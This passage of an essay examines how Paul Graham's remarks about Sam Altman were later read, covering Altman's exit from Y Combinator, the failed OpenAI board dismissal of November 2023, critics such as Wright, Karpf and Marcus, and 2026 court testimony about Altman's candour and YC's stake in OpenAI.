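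They based this on discussions with several YC founders and partners and on documents from the time. They seem to have one date wrong, since they place the line about becoming chairman in a May 2019 post, but it was already in the March one. They add that a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed Altman as YC's chairman in 2021. Altman says that he didn't know about this until much later, that YC never fired him, and that he didn't resist leaving.

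Graham told the magazine that "we didn't have the legal power to fire anyone" and could only "apply moral pressure". After publication he denied on X that he and Livingston had removed Altman because partners distrusted him. He wrote that he insisted on this because false accounts of his actions annoyed him, not to defend Altman. He also gave a different account of the remark about lying. After Altman resigned, a partner told Graham that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham replied that Altman had described everyone as content, and must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that every YC president tends to say everyone is content, and that Ralston had been wrong about it too.

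Much of this is compatible. Graham wrote in 2021, well before anyone was arguing about a firing, that the founders had given up control in the reorganisation, so it is quite believable that they couldn't legally dismiss Altman. They could still press him to go, and asking him to choose between two jobs was in practice asking him to leave one of them if everyone knew which he would pick. "Agreed immediately" and "resisting in practice" can both be true if Altman gave up the presidency at once and then tried to stay on as chairman. This is fairly likely, because it is hard to see why YC would announce him as chairman and then drop the title if everyone had agreed on the terms.

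Altman chose OpenAI over YC, and the accounts differ on whether he could have stayed at YC if he had chosen it instead. Graham says he could have. But if the partners' mistrust was what drove him out, giving up OpenAI wouldn't have let him stay.

The two accounts also conflict on when Graham learned that the partners were unhappy. The New Yorker reports that partners had come to him by 2018, while Altman was still president. Graham says he heard about their unhappiness from a partner after the resignation, and that he and Livingston have since learned to ask the partners themselves. An email or other message from 2018 would do much to settle the question. Farrow and Marantz say they saw documents from the time, but the passage doesn't identify any that shows when Graham learned.

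Of the two versions of the remark about lying, "lying to us all the time" accuses Altman of a habit, while "either out of touch or lying" concerns a single subject and leaves open whether he lied at all. The harsher version comes from people the magazine didn't name. The milder one comes from Graham, who was recalling a private conversation some seven years later and has money at stake, since YC reportedly owns about 0.6% of OpenAI (Gruber, 2026). Neither is obviously more reliable. But even in Graham's version, Altman told YC's founders that the partners were happy when some of them weren't.

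Daring Fireball points out that Graham denies having removed Altman or wanted him to go, but doesn't say in his replies that Altman is honest or trustworthy. In 2014, Graham had called Altman benevolent without being asked.

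## How the old quotes were read once Altman ran OpenAI

When Graham handed YC to Altman in February 2014, his old praise served as a recommendation for the new president. Crowdfund Insider's *Paul Graham Steps Back From Y Combinator, Sam Altman Takes Over* said that Graham counted Altman among the five most interesting founders he knew of, with Steve Jobs and Google's Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The article didn't mention that the list was five years old or that Graham had picked people for their influence on him, so the list looks like a ranking by achievement.

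Journalists were still using Graham this way when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The next day Fortune (2023) supported Altman's reputation as a "wunderkind" with Graham's 2014 statement that Altman "understands startups better than perhaps anyone I know". Three days later another Fortune article (2023) quoted the cannibal remark and correctly explained that it came from a post on fundraising and concerned Altman's ability to succeed with or without investors.

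Other writers read the remark more darkly. The novelist John Lanchester, who took the title of a 2025 essay in the London Review of Books from it, compares its use in two books. He finds it "light-hearted, joshing and essentially complimentary" in Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, but says that in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* it illustrates an unprincipled ambition with "a tinge of sociopathy".

Lanchester's version leans towards Hao's. He puts the cannibals remark straight after another line of Graham's, "Sam is extremely good at becoming powerful", as though Graham were explaining himself. But Graham made the comment about power to a journalist in 2016, eight years after he wrote about the cannibals. Lanchester also writes that Altman "didn't take no for an answer" when Graham tried to put him off for a year, an anecdote Livingston has corrected.

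### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's founders thought AI might be the most dangerous invention in history, so they set the company up as a nonprofit. Its board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to the New Yorker investigation quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*.

On Friday 17 November 2023 this board dismissed Altman. In a statement reproduced in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, the board explained that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to go with him, and more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a petition for his return. By the following Tuesday he had his job back, and several of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

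Altman has said he was going to accept the dismissal until other people fought it. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #16* that Farrow and Marantz's account in the New Yorker is different. They write that Altman went home, set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. An executive told them that watching him outmanoeuvre people that week was like watching "an A.G.I. breaking out of the box", meaning a superhuman AI that talks its way past its guards.

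Readers who knew the cannibal remark understandably took this as confirmation. The directors used their legal power to remove Altman, but he was back in charge within a week. He also seems to have regained his position through the skill Graham had praised in 2008, getting other people to agree to things.

His skill was only part of the reason. Many employees stood to make a lot of money if OpenAI kept growing, as Lanchester notes, and Microsoft had billions of dollars to protect. The directors also argued their case badly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, says that they had come to distrust him but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Altman testified in 2026 that they had given him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026).

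The directors had seventy pages of Slack messages about Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director himself. Farrow and Marantz found no single conclusive piece of evidence in the documents, only many alleged deceptions, each of which might seem minor on its own. It is hard to persuade 770 worried employees with that kind of evidence over a weekend.

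The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted that week, thought the underlying fight was over board votes. Before the dismissal, Altman had tried to remove Helen Toner from the board over a page in an academic paper. In Gwern's reading, her departure would have given him a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Gwern was guessing at Altman's motives, but control of the board mattered because it was the only body that oversaw the chief executive.

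Altman's ability to get his way looks very different at Loopt and at OpenAI. An investor in a small startup wants a founder whom obstacles can't stop. If Altman got his way at Loopt, the investors gained, and few other people had reason to care. At OpenAI, the board was supposed to stop the chief executive if he put the company ahead of everyone else's safety, and a board can't do that job if nobody can stop the chief executive.

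### Wright's island

The journalist Robert Wright opens Nonzero's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor* with the cannibal remark. He wrote the piece in autumn 2024, the week California's governor vetoed an AI regulation bill. Wright takes the joke literally and asks how a person would become king of such an island. He thinks he would start by being extremely nice, then let the islanders give him more and more influence until he could safely drop the act.

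Wright thinks Altman's record fits the talent for power that Graham described in 2016. In May 2023 Altman charmed senators at a hearing by encouraging Congress to regulate companies like his. A year later OpenAI opposed the California bill, even after its rival Anthropic had dropped its initial opposition to a weakened version. In 2022 Altman said that gradual change is better than sudden change. By 2024 he was in talks to raise money for a chip-building project that might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Wright cites. Wright thinks other critics make too much of Altman's wealth. He is more afraid of Altman's talent for power, because he thinks Altman is using it to speed up AI when societies need time to adapt.

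These changes of position would matter whatever Graham had written. His island remark adds a motive for them, but it is hard to test because Altman's opposition to regulation can be read as seeking power and his support for it as winning trust. Wright seems partly aware of this problem, since he writes "Who knows?" after suggesting that Altman may have warned about AI in 2015 to win over Elon Musk, whose money helped start OpenAI.

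By April 2026 this view of Altman was so familiar that Mowshowitz wrote of the New Yorker's allegations of lying, "This is not news." Farrow and Marantz reported that most of the people they interviewed saw in Altman "a relentless will to power". Graham had credited Altman with force of will in 2009 without saying what he wanted, but these people thought he wanted power.

### Karpf's complaint about Graham

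Dave Karpf criticises Graham's habit of praising founders as a special kind of person and treats Altman as a product of it, though he doesn't quote the cannibal remark. He was responding to "Founder Mode", a 2024 essay in which Graham argues that founders can do things hired managers can't. In Karpf's view, YC picks promising young people, tells them they are special, and then presents the ones who succeed as proof that it can recognise character. He argues that YC would pick many winners anyway, because it gets to choose first and has plenty of money. He compares crediting YC's judgment to crediting a basketball team's genius for the player it got with the first pick in the draft.

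Karpf contrasts Altman with Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who died in 2013. Karpf thinks Silicon Valley used to admire people like Swartz, who built things out of curiosity, and that Graham taught it to admire people like Altman.

The argument about selection is good, and it also applies to the portraits of Altman. The contrast with Swartz is weaker, because YC funded both Swartz and Altman in its first batch. Karpf also accuses Graham of thinking that founders shouldn't have to put up with questions. That may be a fair reading of "Founder Mode", but in 2009 Graham wrote that very willful people need someone to argue with them.

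### From a joke to a verdict

Several of these critics move from what Graham saw in Altman to the conclusion that Altman shouldn't be in charge of powerful AI. None of them sets out the whole inference, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Graham knew Altman well, and predicted that he would end up in charge wherever he landed.
2. Graham was right, since Altman came to run YC and then OpenAI, and kept OpenAI after its board dismissed him.
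3. Someone this good at gaining power can also escape the people who are supposed to hold him to account.
4. Whoever runs a company that builds powerful AI must be someone others can hold to account.
5. So Altman should not be trusted with powerful AI.

Graham's joke seems to reflect a settled opinion, even though he made it in an essay about raising money, where his point was that some founders don't need investors, not that Altman would become powerful. He made similar claims when he wasn't joking. In *Five Founders* he wrote that a few people will get whatever they want, and in 2016 he said outright that Altman was good at becoming powerful. This is still one man's opinion, and repeating it doesn't make it better supported.

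Hindsight is a bigger problem for the claim that Graham was right. He has praised many founders, and people quote this line because of what Altman did later. Graham also deserves less credit for foresight because he helped make the prediction come true. He made Altman president of YC, and OpenAI began as one of YC's research projects.

Critics can answer that Swartz, a contemporary of Altman's, judged him more harshly before OpenAI existed. Farrow and Marantz report, in a passage quoted on Daring Fireball, that Swartz told friends shortly before he died that Altman could "never be trusted" and was "a sociopath". John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball and knew Swartz, gives this a lot of weight and says he has never heard of Swartz lying. But Swartz's remarks became public more than thirteen years later, through friends, when Altman was already world-famous, and the quoted passage doesn't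 describe what Swartz had seen Altman do.

The argument that Altman's ability to gain power also lets him escape oversight rests mostly on the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove him in November 2023. That is strong evidence that this board couldn't remove him in practice, but weaker evidence that no board could, because this one gave no examples to support its charge that he lacked candour and had neither the staff nor the main investor on its side.

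Few people dispute that the head of a company like OpenAI should be accountable. When the New Yorker asked Altman whether the job required unusual integrity, he first replied that a lot of businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later sent a statement saying that it does demand "a heightened level of integrity".

Altman's ability to gain power still doesn't show that he would misuse it. Graham treated ability and intent as separate in 2014, when he called Altman effective "and yet" benevolent. Showing that Altman would misuse power requires evidence of how he has used it, and critics have some that doesn't depend on Graham. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, former directors testified that they had removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI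 Chat With Musk* (2026). Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that he undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman answered "I believe so" when asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy.

The inference also needs no claim about Altman's character if its conclusion is about oversight. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic, partly argues this way. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asks whether people would want Altman deciding alone to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus wouldn't, and he wants some outside review. He also distrusts Altman personally, but the question would be reasonable to ask about an honest chief executive too. Farrow and Marantz also discuss the possibility that the real problem is "structural, not just personal" on the podcast episode *Ronan Farrow and Andrew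 Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem*.

### Graham's silence and YC's stake

Gruber thinks a statement from Graham that Altman is honest would carry "tremendous weight", and he finds it conspicuous that Graham's April 2026 denials don't include one.

Silence is usually weak evidence, and Graham had said he wasn't posting to defend Altman. But the whole argument that month was about whether Altman could be trusted.

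Graham may also have had a financial reason to vouch for Altman. A month later Gruber asked how much of OpenAI belongs to YC, whose research arm had helped to start it. Someone who knows several OpenAI investors told him that YC owns about 0.6%, worth a little over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time. Gruber argues that journalists should disclose this stake when they quote Graham as a character reference, though he doesn't think it invalidates Graham's opinion of Altman.

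The 0.6% comes from a single unnamed source. Gruber also writes that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake, which is less certain because the holding belongs to YC, and it isn't public how much of YC Graham and Livingston still own. They would need about two-fifths of YC's stake to have $2 billion. Even a far smaller share would be a lot of money, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the exact figure.

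Disclosure matters only for what Graham has said since OpenAI began. OpenAI didn't exist when he made the cannibal remark in 2008, when his interest was in Loopt, or at the time of the 2014 announcement. His silence is slightly more significant because an investor in OpenAI gains if the public trusts its chief executive, and Graham still didn't say that he trusted Altman. But he may have thought that nobody would believe an endorsement from him.

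Altman also shares in the stake. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and in May 2026 he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through YC. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that Musk's lawyer suggested Altman had misled the senators. Altman's lawyers responded with a brief complaining of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in the cross-examination. The interest was relevant to the senator's question, which was whether Altman made a lot of money from AI, though an indirect interest is easy to leave out of a quick answer.

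### Altman's answers

Altman replied to his critics on his blog on 10 April 2026, a few days after the New Yorker article and less than a day after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He doesn't mention Graham, but much of the post concerns the question that the cannibal remark now raises. Altman (2026) compares the desire to be the one who controls artificial general intelligence to the "ring of power", and says that it "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology widely so that no one has the ring. He also writes that the democratic process has to remain more powerful than companies.

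Altman offers one piece of evidence from his own past: he refused to give Musk unilateral control of OpenAI. He told the jury the following month that when Musk was asked what would happen to that control after he died, Musk said maybe it should pass to his children. Mowshowitz, who does not admire Altman, finds Altman's account of the break more accurate than Musk's. The refusal does show Altman opposing control by one person, though that person was his rival.

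Altman also admits that he handled the conflict with the old board badly, and says that being "conflict-averse" has caused great pain for him and OpenAI. Graham's essays leave out this side of him, but it fits Altman's memory of being eager to please at 19. It also partly fits the account of an OpenAI board member, who told the New Yorker that Altman has a strong desire to be liked and an almost "sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. Altman and the board member, one of his harshest critics, both describe a man who wants to please people, but they disagree about whether he cares what happens afterwards.

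In September 2026 Altman told Fortune that running YC had taught him that a leader can govern but doesn't get to rule. Asked in the same interview about pressure from investors, he said, according to Sataua, that if AI development had to slow down he would tell them the decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now", and that this was "not a hard decision". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) also reports his view that safety should determine how fast the company moves.

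The comparison with YC is limited because the founders' right to ignore Altman limited his power there, while OpenAI's employees work for him. Governments, competitors and investors put pressure on the company, as he says, but the board is the body that can dismiss him, and its attempt to do so in 2023 failed.
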